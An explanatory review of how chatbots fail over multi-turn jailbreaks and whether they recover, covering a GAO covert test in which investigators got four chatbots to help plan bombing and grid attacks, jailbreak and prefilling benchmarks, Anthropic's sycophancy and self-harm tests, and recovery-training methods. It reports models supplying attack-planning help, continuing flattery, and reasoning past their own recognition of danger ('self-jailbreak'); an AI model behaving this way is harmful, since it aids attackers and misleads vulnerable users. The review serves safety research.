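The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested four finished products, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026 and described the results that November in *Artificial Intelligence*. In less than 12 hours each, all four supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, two for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. They found that it wasn't new, but that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

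In every case, the platforms' safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around these measures with common techniques. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds from the full report that the investigators first used prepared prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and succeeded only after improvising follow-ups based on the answers.

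The tests have clear limits. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once and that all the companies have since changed their safeguards. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies also objected to the lack of a control group to show whether a search engine would have yielded the same material.

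Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and judged that three, or about one in 108, fell short of its current policy. One cannot tell from this count whether the three came in a row, which would suggest that one failure led to the next. Much of the useful information may also have been spread over replies that were each acceptable, in which case the count misses most of the harm.

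### What changes inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look inside the model for the effects of earlier turns. The model converts each token of text into long lists of numbers, and certain patterns in those numbers go with certain behaviours. Arditi and colleagues studied single requests and found a pattern linked to refusal. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing.

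Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, studied conversations designed to lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. The model's internal state moved steadily away from the patterns linked to refusal. It also shifted suddenly when the conversation gave the model a role to play.

One explanation is that the model's earlier replies remain in its input and serve as examples of how the assistant behaves in this conversation. Several concessions therefore make another more likely, just as several refusals make another refusal more likely. A model that strongly tends to refuse a request in a new conversation can be much less likely to refuse it after giving some ground.

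The same mechanism could explain the opposite trends in *ADVERSA* and Salmani and Lewis's study. Li and colleagues observed that explicit refusals can reinforce later ones, which matches the firmer refusals in *ADVERSA*. The models in Salmani and Lewis's study began making concessions by about their second reply, and those concessions may have led to more. If so, a conversation's first few replies have a lasting effect on whether the model refuses or concedes.

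Li and colleagues ended each conversation once the model had fully complied, so their evidence covers the drift before a complete failure but not recovery afterward. It suggests that small concessions make large ones more likely. A complete failure may make another more likely for the same reason, since the harmful reply becomes one more example in the conversation, but they did not test this. Outsiders also can't check whether Claude or ChatGPT drifts in the same way, because their parameters are not public.

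### Many turns or many tries?

A simpler explanation for why long conversations go wrong is resampling. A model's replies are partly random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the next attempt, and a user who sends ten messages has ten chances. If this explanation is right, ten separate conversations of one message each would work about as well as one conversation of ten messages.

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, notes that one method may succeed more often than another because it uses better prompts, makes better decisions about how to proceed, or simply makes more attempts. Most published methods combine these three factors.

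Resampling could account for much of what Cisco found. If each try against GPT-5.4 succeeds at the single-turn rate of 2.74%, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9726¹⁰, or 24%, almost exactly the multi-turn rate. The same calculation gives 10% for five tries against Claude Opus 4.5 and 75% for seven against Gemini 3 Pro, again close to the measured figures. This doesn't prove that resampling is the cause, since real prompts differ in strength and attackers adapt, but it makes a large gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates only weak evidence that conversation history matters.

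*MultiBreak* (2026), another benchmark, offers a fairer comparison because it tested the same harmful aims with single prompts and with whole conversations, allowing one attempt at each. The conversations exposed more failures. Messages that looked benign on their own became effective as part of a dialogue, which resampling would not explain. However, a separate automated method wrote the single prompts, so some of the difference may be due to the quality of that method.

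The two explanations differ most clearly in what should happen after the first failure. A calculation with three hypothetical chatbots shows how:

- **Resampling:** every reply has a 10% chance of being unsafe, whatever came before.
- **History dependence:** the chance is 10% until the first unsafe reply and 50% for every reply after it.
- **Uneven requests:** one request in five hits a weak spot, where every reply has a 50% chance of being unsafe. The other four never succeed. History has no effect.

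| | Resampling | History dependence | Uneven requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply is unsafe | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| At least one of ten replies is unsafe | 65% | 65% | 20% |
| Reply after the first unsafe one is also unsafe | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Average misalignment length of the first failure | 1.1 turns | 2 turns | 2 turns |
| Tenth reply is unsafe | 10% | 35% | 10% |

The chatbots with resampling and history dependence behave identically until the first failure, so they have the same chance of failing at least once, 1 − 0.9¹⁰. A test that stops at the first failure therefore can't distinguish them, however many conversations it includes. With resampling, the reply after a failure is probably safe, and the average misalignment length is 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1 turns. With history dependence, the average is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 turns, and even after the model recovers, it has a 50% chance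 of relapsing on the next reply.

When some requests are more likely than others to make a model fail, the resulting pattern can be mistaken for history dependence. In both cases, half of first failures are immediately followed by a second. But when the requests are uneven, the first failure only shows that the user has found a weak spot that was there from the start. So if researchers pool conversations about many different requests and find that failures cluster, they haven't shown that one failure causes another.

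The two differ in the last row of the table. With history dependence, the share of unsafe replies rises as more conversations have their first failure. Before the tenth reply, 61.3% of conversations have already had one, so the share at that reply is 0.613 × 0.5 + 0.387 × 0.1, or about 35%. With resampling or uneven requests, the share stays at 10%.

Salmani and Lewis found that this share rose steeply. On the weapons request, none of the 60 first replies from the three models was unsafe, but by the sixth reply between 39% and 48% were. If each reply were a fresh draw with the same odds, nearly all of the sixth replies should have been safe too. Differences between requests cannot explain the rise either, because they repeated the same two requests throughout. This is the best evidence here against pure resampling, at least for small open models, provided the classifier's standard did not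 shift as the conversations grew.

The decline in average safety at greater depths is weaker evidence that earlier failures cause later ones. Models may attend unevenly to different parts of a long text, as Salmani and Lewis note, so safety might decline with length even in a conversation with no unsafe replies. The average at each depth can't rule this out. An experimenter could take a conversation with an unsafe reply, copy it with that reply replaced by a refusal of similar length, and send the same next message in both versions. If the model fails more often in the original, the earlier failure is responsible. The next message would have to make sense after either reply. "What comes next?", for example, would mean little after a refusal.

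The results in *ADVERSA* fit the pattern of uneven requests better than the other two patterns, since nearly all the failures came right at the start of a conversation. Commercial models may therefore behave differently from small open ones, but four failures are too few to establish that.

The right response to a failure depends on which explanation holds. If resampling is the main cause, an operator should limit how many tries a user gets, and editing the conversation would achieve little. If history dependence is the main cause, removing the unsafe reply from the context might lower the risk at every later turn. Limiting tries also requires the operator to act in time. Raw Story reports that in the GAO's tests, one platform locked the investigators' account only after giving them the information.

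## Do models return to safe behaviour without outside help?

A model may return to safe replies on its own, even when no operator steps in. Earlier research looked at recovery after a prompt from someone else. *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) trained two chatbots to respond gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark, and both gave safe replies more often afterwards. Jailbreakers and users with growing delusions don't raise such objections, so the model gets no hint from them that something has gone wrong.

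Sorokoletova and colleagues, whose labelling scheme the eight-turn example used, set out to measure whether models return to safe behaviour without outside help. As far as they know, nobody had studied this systematically in multi-turn conversations before.

### The student experiment

Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome had two hours to jailbreak Minerva-7B, a language model developed at the same university. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian. The researchers kept 597 of these, containing 2,454 turns. They dropped tasks that matched none of their classifier's harm categories, such as getting the model to reveal its hidden instructions. When a student had tried several variants of one attack, they kept only the longest and most refined.

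A classifier, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, then labelled every user message and every reply safe or unsafe. Sorokoletova and colleagues call the resulting sequence of labels a safety trajectory. Each turn in it is one of four kinds:

| User's message | Model's reply | Kind of turn |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Benign exchange |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Successful attack |
| Safe | Unsafe | Broken alignment |
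| Unsafe | Safe | Resistance |

A model can recover along two paths. On the upper path, the user's message at that turn is unsafe and the model resists it. On the lower path, the message and the answer are both safe.

The researchers repeated the analysis with the 8-billion-parameter version of the classifier. The averages in the lower part of the table cover only conversations in which the model recovered.

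| | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe reply | 202 | 193 |
| Of these, with at least one recovery | 87 (43%) | 66 (34%) |
| With more than one recovery | 19 | 5 |
| Average conversation length | 9.8 turns | 8.3 turns |
| Average turns before the first recovery | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Average misalignment length | 1.63 turns | 2.14 turns |
| Average recovery duration | 3.69 turns | 2.34 turns |

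On these figures, the model recovered in a large minority of the conversations where it had behaved unsafely. It usually recovered after about two unsafe turns, then stayed safe for two to four turns.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also say that recoveries were often temporary. By the smaller classifier's labels, 19 of the 87 conversations recovered more than once, so they must have relapsed in between, but by the larger one's labels only 5 of 66 did. More conversations may have relapsed, because one that relapsed and stayed unsafe would count as having only one recovery. The paper doesn't report how many recoveries were absolute, meaning that they lasted to the end of the conversation.

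### When the user stops first

The paper's example trajectory shows how hard it is to interpret a recovery. A student was trying to make the model produce racial insults. The model's first four replies were unsafe, the fifth was safe, the sixth unsafe and the seventh safe. That makes two recoveries, but the classifier labelled the student's messages at both turns safe, so those messages may not have been pushing the model towards an unsafe reply.

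Only recoveries on the upper path show a model resisting a continuing attack. Sorokoletova and colleagues define the two paths but don't report how many of the 87 recoveries took each, so many could be like the two in the example. Even a recovery on the upper path need not involve any correction, because the model may have refused a request that it would have granted on another try.

The count can also understate recovery, because the students generally moved to a new task once they considered an attack successful. Many conversations therefore probably ended on an unsafe reply and were counted as unrecovered, even though the model had no further turn in which to recover. If all 115 unrecovered conversations ended at their first unsafe reply, the model recovered every time it had the chance. If they all continued for many turns, the figure is the 43% in the table. The true figure could be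 anywhere between these two.

Conversations with a recovery averaged 9.8 turns, compared with about 3.1 for the rest and 4.1 across all 597. This may be partly because long conversations give a model more chances to fail and then recover. A refusal may also make a conversation longer, because it gives the student a reason to keep trying.

### Recoveries that may be labelling errors

The researchers checked the classifiers against human judgments of whether each jailbreak attempt had succeeded. For each classifier, they counted a conversation as unsafe if the classifier had flagged any reply in it. The smaller classifier agreed with the human judgments on 77% of conversations and the larger one on 70%.

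Those figures are less reassuring than they seem, because most of the agreement is on safe conversations. Going by the published percentages, the smaller classifier and the human raters agreed on about 460 conversations, of which both called only about 74 unsafe. The classifier flagged 202 conversations as unsafe, and in the other 128 or so the raters had judged that the attack failed. At least 13 of the 87 recoveries must come from those 128 conversations, and most of the 87 could. Labelling all 597 conversations safe without reading them would have matched the human raters about 86% of the time.

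This calculation is rough. The figures for the two classifiers imply different totals for the jailbreaks that people judged successful, about 83 and about 116, which should be the same. Some of the disagreement between the classifiers and the people is also not error. One unsafe reply doesn't make a jailbreak successful, so a classifier can correctly flag a reply as unsafe in a conversation where people correctly judge that the jailbreak failed. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and present the numbers as preliminary results from a new method.

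False alarms are a particular problem when measuring recovery, because they can make a safe model appear to fail often and correct itself almost at once. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe reply, but a classifier wrongly flags 5% of its replies at random. About 40% of ten-turn conversations will then contain at least one flag. The classifier will usually label the next reply safe, so about 92% of the flagged conversations will appear to contain a recovery, and the average misalignment length will be just over one turn.

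### Why the averages flatter a model that never recovers

Even with better labels, the average misalignment length would be biased. Only failures that end have a misalignment length, so the average leaves out every conversation in which the model stayed unsafe.

Suppose two chatbots each have ten conversations in which a reply is unsafe, and the user continues the attack for ten turns from that point:

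| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers after 1 unsafe turn | 5 conversations | 5 conversations |
| Recovers after 5 unsafe turns | 5 conversations | none |
| Never recovers | none | 5 conversations |
| Average misalignment length | 3 turns | 1 turn |
| Total unsafe turns before recovery or the end | 30 | 55 |

Chatbot B is clearly worse, despite its better average. If its developer fixed the five conversations in which it never recovers, so that it recovered after five turns, its average would triple. Sorokoletova and colleagues write that systems more resistant to jailbreaking should minimise misalignment length, but a developer with that target could score better by leaving the worst failures unfixed.

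A related problem is that recovery duration can understate how long a model would stay safe. If a student leaves one turn after a recovery, the duration is one turn, even if the model would have stayed safe for fifty. Sorokoletova and colleagues note that a longer duration clearly means greater robustness only when the recovery ends in a relapse, rather than because the conversation ended. Their published averages combine both cases.

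### Differences between kinds of harm

Sorokoletova and colleagues also compared the five harm categories that had at least five recoveries under each classifier. In each cell, the smaller classifier's figure comes first.

| Category | Average misalignment length | Average recovery duration | Recoveries per flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.82 / 1.78 | 2.61 / 2.50 | 0.44 / 0.25 |
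| Hate | 1.25 / 2.63 | 5.81 / 2.28 | 0.47 / 0.38 |
| Non-violent crimes | 1.33 / 1.80 | 2.17 / 2.67 | 0.32 / 0.25 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 2.83 / 2.25 | 2.25 / 2.20 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Privacy | 2.00 / 2.30 | 3.83 / 1.17 | 0.64 / 0.50 |

One paper concludes that the model it tested recovered best from the two kinds of crime and from hate, and worst from weapons and privacy violations. It suggests this is because rules about crime and hate are more explicit, while what counts as a privacy violation often depends on context.

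The table gives little support for any ranking. Failures in the hate category were the shortest of the five categories under one classifier and the longest under the other. The weapons averages are based on six and eight recoveries. Privacy ranks low because of its poor averages, but it had the most recoveries per flagged conversation under both classifiers. Sorokoletova and colleagues rank the categories differently on their project page. They put intellectual property among the most recoverable, although the larger classifier detected only three recoveries in that category.

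### Anthropic's prefilling test

The student experiment depended on failures happening on their own. Prefilling instead starts a model from a conversation that has already gone wrong. In a December 2025 post about its users' wellbeing, Anthropic describes a test that used real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users had shared through the feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies and had sometimes handled the conversations badly. A newer model continued each conversation from the middle, and Anthropic measured how often it responded appropriately.

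The table compares the results with those of two other tests on the same subject. One used single messages that clearly indicated risk, and the other used whole conversations designed for the test.

| Appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Whole conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

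The tests use different material, so only scores within the same row can be compared. The three models are within two percentage points of each other on single messages but up to 55 points apart on prefilled conversations. A developer who tested only first replies would have concluded that Opus 4.1 was nearly as safe as its successor and missed that it usually failed to return to safe behaviour in a conversation that had already gone wrong.

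Some summaries give 70% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic originally published that figure, which came from an earlier version of the model, but later corrected its post.

The test is hard because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. The tendency probably comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In most text, a speaker who has taken one position for ten messages keeps it in the eleventh, so the most likely continuation is more of the same. To recover, the model has to write something that its previous replies make unlikely. In a conversation about self-harm, it also has to change direction without seeming to abandon the user.

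Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, and the results were much worse. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet all three had scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions in new conversations started by an automated tester. A model that seldom starts flattering a user may therefore still continue flattery that is already in the conversation.

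Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes more than users liked, and reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. Unlike in the self-harm test, the company also didn't select these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The scores are still a bad sign for users in delusional spirals, who need the chatbot to contradict what it told them earlier.

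Even the 91% probably overstates how well Opus 4.5 would recover from its own mistakes. An older model made the mistakes in the test, and Opus 4.5 might have handled many of those conversations well from the beginning. When a model fails on its own, something in the conversation has already overcome its training and may also prevent it from recovering. *Self-ReSET* avoids this problem by prefilling models with unsafe reasoning they generated themselves. Anthropic's score also doesn't measure what happens after the correction, so a model that would relapse as soon as the user objected could still get full marks.

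### Later results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's safety tests, ranks the model first on the self-harm prefilling test, though its score was within the margin of error of Opus 4.5's. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6, released the same month, did better than Sonnet 4.5 and about as well as Opus 4.6.

However, Anthropic's experts read Sonnet 4.6's conversations and found faults that the automated grading had not been designed to catch. The model sometimes referred users to crisis services too late or failed to refer them at all, offered itself as an alternative to a helpline, and agreed with users' fears about seeking help. An automated grader can count such a reply as a successful recovery.

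In April, Anthropic published new scores for its whole-conversation test, using graders revised to look for these faults. Opus 4.6's score fell from 82% to 64% and Sonnet 4.6's from 98% to 76%. The margins of error are up to 14 points, but the change in grading moved the scores about as much as a new generation of models had. The prefilling scores might also fall under stricter criteria.

Recent system cards make the trend hard to follow. In June, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefilled text than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests on suicide and self-harm using single messages and simulated conversations, but no prefilling result. The model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of the simulated conversations by itself and in 94% with the standing instructions it receives on Claude's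 website. The 2025 prefilling test omitted those instructions, so users of the website may see better recoveries than it measured. Experts who reviewed the new model's conversations on other harmful subjects also found that it sometimes took the first step towards a relapse by relaxing a limit it had already set.

### What a better test would record

A sound test would continue the attack for a fixed number of turns after the first unsafe reply, even if the model had already given the attacker everything they wanted. Salmani and Lewis's simulated users did continue in this way, but the published results give the share of safe replies at each depth and don't track what happened after each failure. Sorokoletova and colleagues plan to encourage longer conversations in future rounds. The test would also need to label each user message as harmful or harmless, so that refusing a harmful request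 and answering a harmless one are counted separately.

People would label each reply, because labels for whole conversations can't show when a failure began or ended. This is feasible at the scale of the student experiment, which had 2,454 turns.

The results would include every failure, with the turn at which it ended or was last observed, so that estimates can allow for users who leave. Suppose a model fails in 100 conversations and 30 users stop at once. The other 70 continue the attack, and the model recovers on its next reply in 35 of those conversations (50%). Of the 35 users who still have an unsafe model, 10 stop and 25 continue, and the model recovers in 5 of those 25 conversations (20%). The estimated chance of recovery within two turns is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8), or 60%. Dividing the 40 recoveries by the 100 failures would give only 40%.

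The estimate is unbiased only if the conversations that users left would have gone like the ones they continued. The Sapienza students left because they had succeeded, so the conversations they left may have been the ones where the model was least likely to recover. A simulated user that never leaves avoids this bias, as long as it keeps to its objective.

Tests should measure relapses the same way. After each recovery, a test would track the model until its next unsafe reply or the end of observation, and report the share of recoveries that lasted through, for example, one, five and ten more turns of attack.

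## Can a model be trained to stop and correct a harmful answer it has begun?

Models usually refuse in the first few words of an answer or not at all. Ordinary safety training teaches them to refuse at the start but gives them almost no practice in stopping a harmful answer partway through. Since 2024, researchers have tried to add that practice to training.

### Why safety training mostly affects the first few words

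In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Meta's chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already finish a refusal, so safety training only had to teach it to start one.

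Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. The probability that a model writes a particular harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. If the model gets past that token anyway, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before training. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. When the researchers prefilled its reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%.

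The usual training methods rarely teach a model to stop and correct a harmful answer it has begun. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself wrote, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are few harmful openings left to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to models' tendency to stay consistent, which also makes Anthropic's prefilling test hard. They measured the probability that two Llama base models assigned to each successive token of a harmful answer or a refusal. In both cases, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off.

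The model's confidence in the later tokens also weakens the training. If a model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its prediction to parameter changes is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. As ε approaches zero, the later tokens of a refusal contribute almost nothing to training, which mainly changes the model's predictions of the early ones. The theorem describes an ideal case, but the measured probabilities were around one half, where the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Lyu and colleagues accept that their measurements support only a weaker version of the claim.

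The same tendency can appear later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long refusal, so protecting the opening of an answer is not enough.

### Practising a change of direction

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from a harmful start, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Text that switches from a harmful answer to a refusal is incoherent, so it rarely occurs in normal training data. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

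| Attack | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated prompt search, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated prompt search, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

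The new training slightly lowered the model's score on a test of general usefulness, in which a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the safety tests used existing attacks, none of which targeted the new training.

The protection also weakens as the harmful opening grows. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on Google's Gemma-2-9B in *Any-Depth Alignment*. With 500 tokens of harmful text already in place, the trained model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1% for the original model. Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

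### Starting again with a reset token

A model trained with Qi and colleagues' method can stop, but its answer still contains whatever it wrote before stopping. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software deletes everything before it from the answer.

They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, starting from base models, on 12,260 pairs of answers to general prompts and 1,367 pairs on safety. Each safety pair had one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt. The training had two stages:

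1. **Supervised training.** The researchers cut the unsafe answer at random points until a classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled the fragment unsafe. The model then learned to follow that fragment with the reset token and the safe answer. It did not learn to write the fragment itself, because that would have made harmful openings more likely.
2. **Preference training.** The model learned to favour one of two answers. It learned to prefer an unsafe fragment followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. To discourage needless resets, it also learned to prefer a plain safe answer over a safe fragment followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

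The models learned to use the reset token mainly in the preference stage. After supervised training alone, Llama used it on 0.2% of harmful test prompts and Gemma on 2.4%. After both stages, Llama used it on 49.9% and Gemma on 60.6%.

The user never receives the discarded draft, but it stays in the model's context while the model writes the replacement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping it there helps the model write something safer. If the software also removed the draft from the context, the model would start again from the same prompt and could easily make the same mistake.

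Training with resets reduced the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma, compared with training on the same data without resets. Llama Guard 2 was used both to choose the training fragments and to label these answers, so any kind of harm it overlooks would be missing from both the fragments and the count of unsafe answers. Usefulness changed little, with scores on a ten-point test of general ability rising from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and falling from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

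The models also faced attacks, including one by an attacker who knew about the reset token, had the model's parameters, and searched for prompts that would make a reset unlikely.

| Attack | Llama success rate, before and after | Gemma success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% → 2.6% | 50.4% → 11.6% |
| Automated prompt search | 62.5% → 16.5% | 77.0% → 32.0% |
| Automated rewriting of known jailbreaks | 84.0% → 37.0% | 82.0% → 60.0% |
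| Search by the informed attacker | 73.0% → 21.0% | 82.0% → 27.5% |

Backtracking helped against every attack. Rewritten jailbreaks were more successful than the informed attacker against both models, even though nobody had designed them to defeat resets, so the informed attacker's results are not a worst case.

Backtracking also helps against users who retry the same prompt. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt, the ordinary Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the backtracking model.

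Many resets were probably unnecessary. Llama reset on about half of the harmful prompts, although the version without resets gave unsafe answers to only about 5% of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discard safe drafts. The trained model may also begin harmful answers more often than before, because it can now discard them. On harmful prompts, users waited an extra second on average for the first useful words, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

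### Going back only as far as necessary

When a model has written several pages of good code and one offensive comment, a full reset needlessly discards the good code. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the harmful passage. The model writes a special token, repeats the passage exactly, writes a second token, then gives a safe replacement and continues. Each kind of harm has its own tokens, so an operator can, for example, adjust how readily the model corrects medical advice without changing how it handles racism.

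BSAFE was tested on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models by prefilling their answers with text that turned harmful partway through. On 100 examples made for the study, Gemma-2-9B continued the harmful answer in 52% of cases with ordinary training, 45% with a reset method and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison probably favours BSAFE, because the test examples follow the same pattern as its training data. BSAFE left mathematics scores almost unchanged. The tests covered only prefilling, so they provide little evidence about jailbreaks in a user's own message.

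Training on BSAFE's kind of data also made chat answers much worse, which the mathematics scores did not show. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), compared general chat answers from a model trained on such data with an ordinary chatbot's. A stronger model preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers only 28.2% of the time. The training answers had been generic and of low quality.

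The new method therefore starts from good answers that the model wrote itself and inserts a harmful passage at a plausible point, so the researchers know exactly how long the passage is and how the answer should continue. Trained on this data, the model won 49.4% of comparisons. The correction is also shorter, because the model names the kind of harm and gives the number of tokens to delete instead of repeating the harmful passage. As with a full reset, the deleted text stays in the model's context, and separate software removes it from what the user sees.

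After supervised training on 300,000 such examples, the model practises on its own answers. Another language model, the critic, checks each one for harmful passages, and the training gives these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Writes harmful text, deletes it and continues well | +1 |
| Writes harmful text, deletes it but continues badly | −0.2 |
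| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Leaves harmful text in the answer | −1 |

Training rewards a corrected answer as much as one that was safe from the start, so it does little to discourage harmful drafts as long as the model deletes them. One of the paper's tests suggests that the model still often writes them. The rate of harmful answers fell from 24% with ordinary training to 1% with the new method, but it was 18% when the researchers stopped the newly trained model from backtracking. Deletion thus accounted for 17 of the 23 percentage points of improvement, and a user who could watch the drafts would have seen much less improvement.

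Overall, this method still has the best results of those that delete text. Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the rate of harmful answers to a set of real users' harmful queries fell from 24–28% to 1–2%. Supervised training alone reduced it only to 14–17%. Scores for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by less than half a percentage point. Even with a poor critic, which was right 82% of the time, the rate of harmful answers was 2–4%.

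Sel and colleagues report that the success rate of automated prompt search fell from 65.6% to 4.7% on one test set and from 36.5% to 4.3% on another. These "before" figures, and the two "before" figures for changed sampling settings, are identical to those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sel and colleagues otherwise tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so the "before" and "after" figures may come from different models. An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to suppress backtracking had the same success rates, 4.7% and 4.3%. That is encouraging, but the informed attack may have gained nothing because it was weak.

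### Correcting the reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In it, a model can identify a request as harmful, but a later step can override that judgement. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this self-jailbreak in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*.

Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers in the main analysis and for 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. In 57% of DeepSeek-R1's self-jailbreaks, the model reasoned that including a warning was enough to make a harmful answer acceptable. In another 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for instance by assuming that the user was a student. In most of the unsafe answers, therefore, the model had recognized the danger but answered anyway.

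Mao and colleagues tried two remedies. For Safety Backtrack, they kept the flawed reasoning and trained the model to add a check that corrects it. For Safety Recomposition, they rewrote the flawed steps, so the model learned from reasoning that never went wrong. The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

| | Original model | Safety Backtrack | Safety Recomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, average of five tests | 39.8% | 9.9% | 6.1% |
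| Reasoning score, average of four tests | 85.8 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Here the model trained to reason soundly did better than the one trained to recover. On the smaller Qwen3-8B, the two were almost equally safe. This is one of the few direct comparisons between training for prevention and training for recovery, and it shows no advantage for recovery. However, it measured only final answers and did not start both models from reasoning that had already gone wrong, where recovery training should help most.

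The experiment also supports Zhang, Chi and colleagues' decision not to train their models to write the unsafe fragment. When Mao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write the flawed reasoning as well as the correction, unsafe answers on one jailbreak test rose from 8.0% to 22.4%.

*Self-ReSET* (May 2026) tackles a different weakness, which is that models usually practise on mistakes someone else prepared. Its training works as follows:

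1. The model reasons about a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, while a separate classifier labels every token of the reasoning.
2. If two tokens in a row look unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to that point.
3. The model later continues from this stored reasoning. It earns a reward if its final answer is safe and, for harmless prompts, also helpful.
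4. The store holds only the 256 most recent failures, so the model practises on mistakes it still makes.

*Self-ReSET* compares this with RECAP, a 2025 method that starts some of the training from a fixed set of flawed reasoning. That reasoning leads towards compliance with harmful prompts and needless refusal of harmless ones. The paper also compares it with reinforcement learning that uses the same rewards but no flawed starting points. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

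| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.9% | 51.2% | 44.0% |
| Same rewards, no flawed starts | 29.5% | 12.2% | 17.2% |
| RECAP | 25.1% | 7.0% | 19.8% |
| Self-ReSET | 8.7% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

Much of the improvement comes from the rewards alone. On Qwen3-8B, training on fixed examples of flawed reasoning gave no further improvement, but practice on the model's own recent failures cut the remaining unsafe answers by more than two thirds. The RECAP figures come from a re-implementation because its code was not yet public.

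The models remained about as useful after training. Their scores on a competition mathematics test rose by one to three points. Two of the models complied more often than before with harmless requests that look risky, while Qwen3-8B's compliance rate fell from 98.8% to 96.4%.

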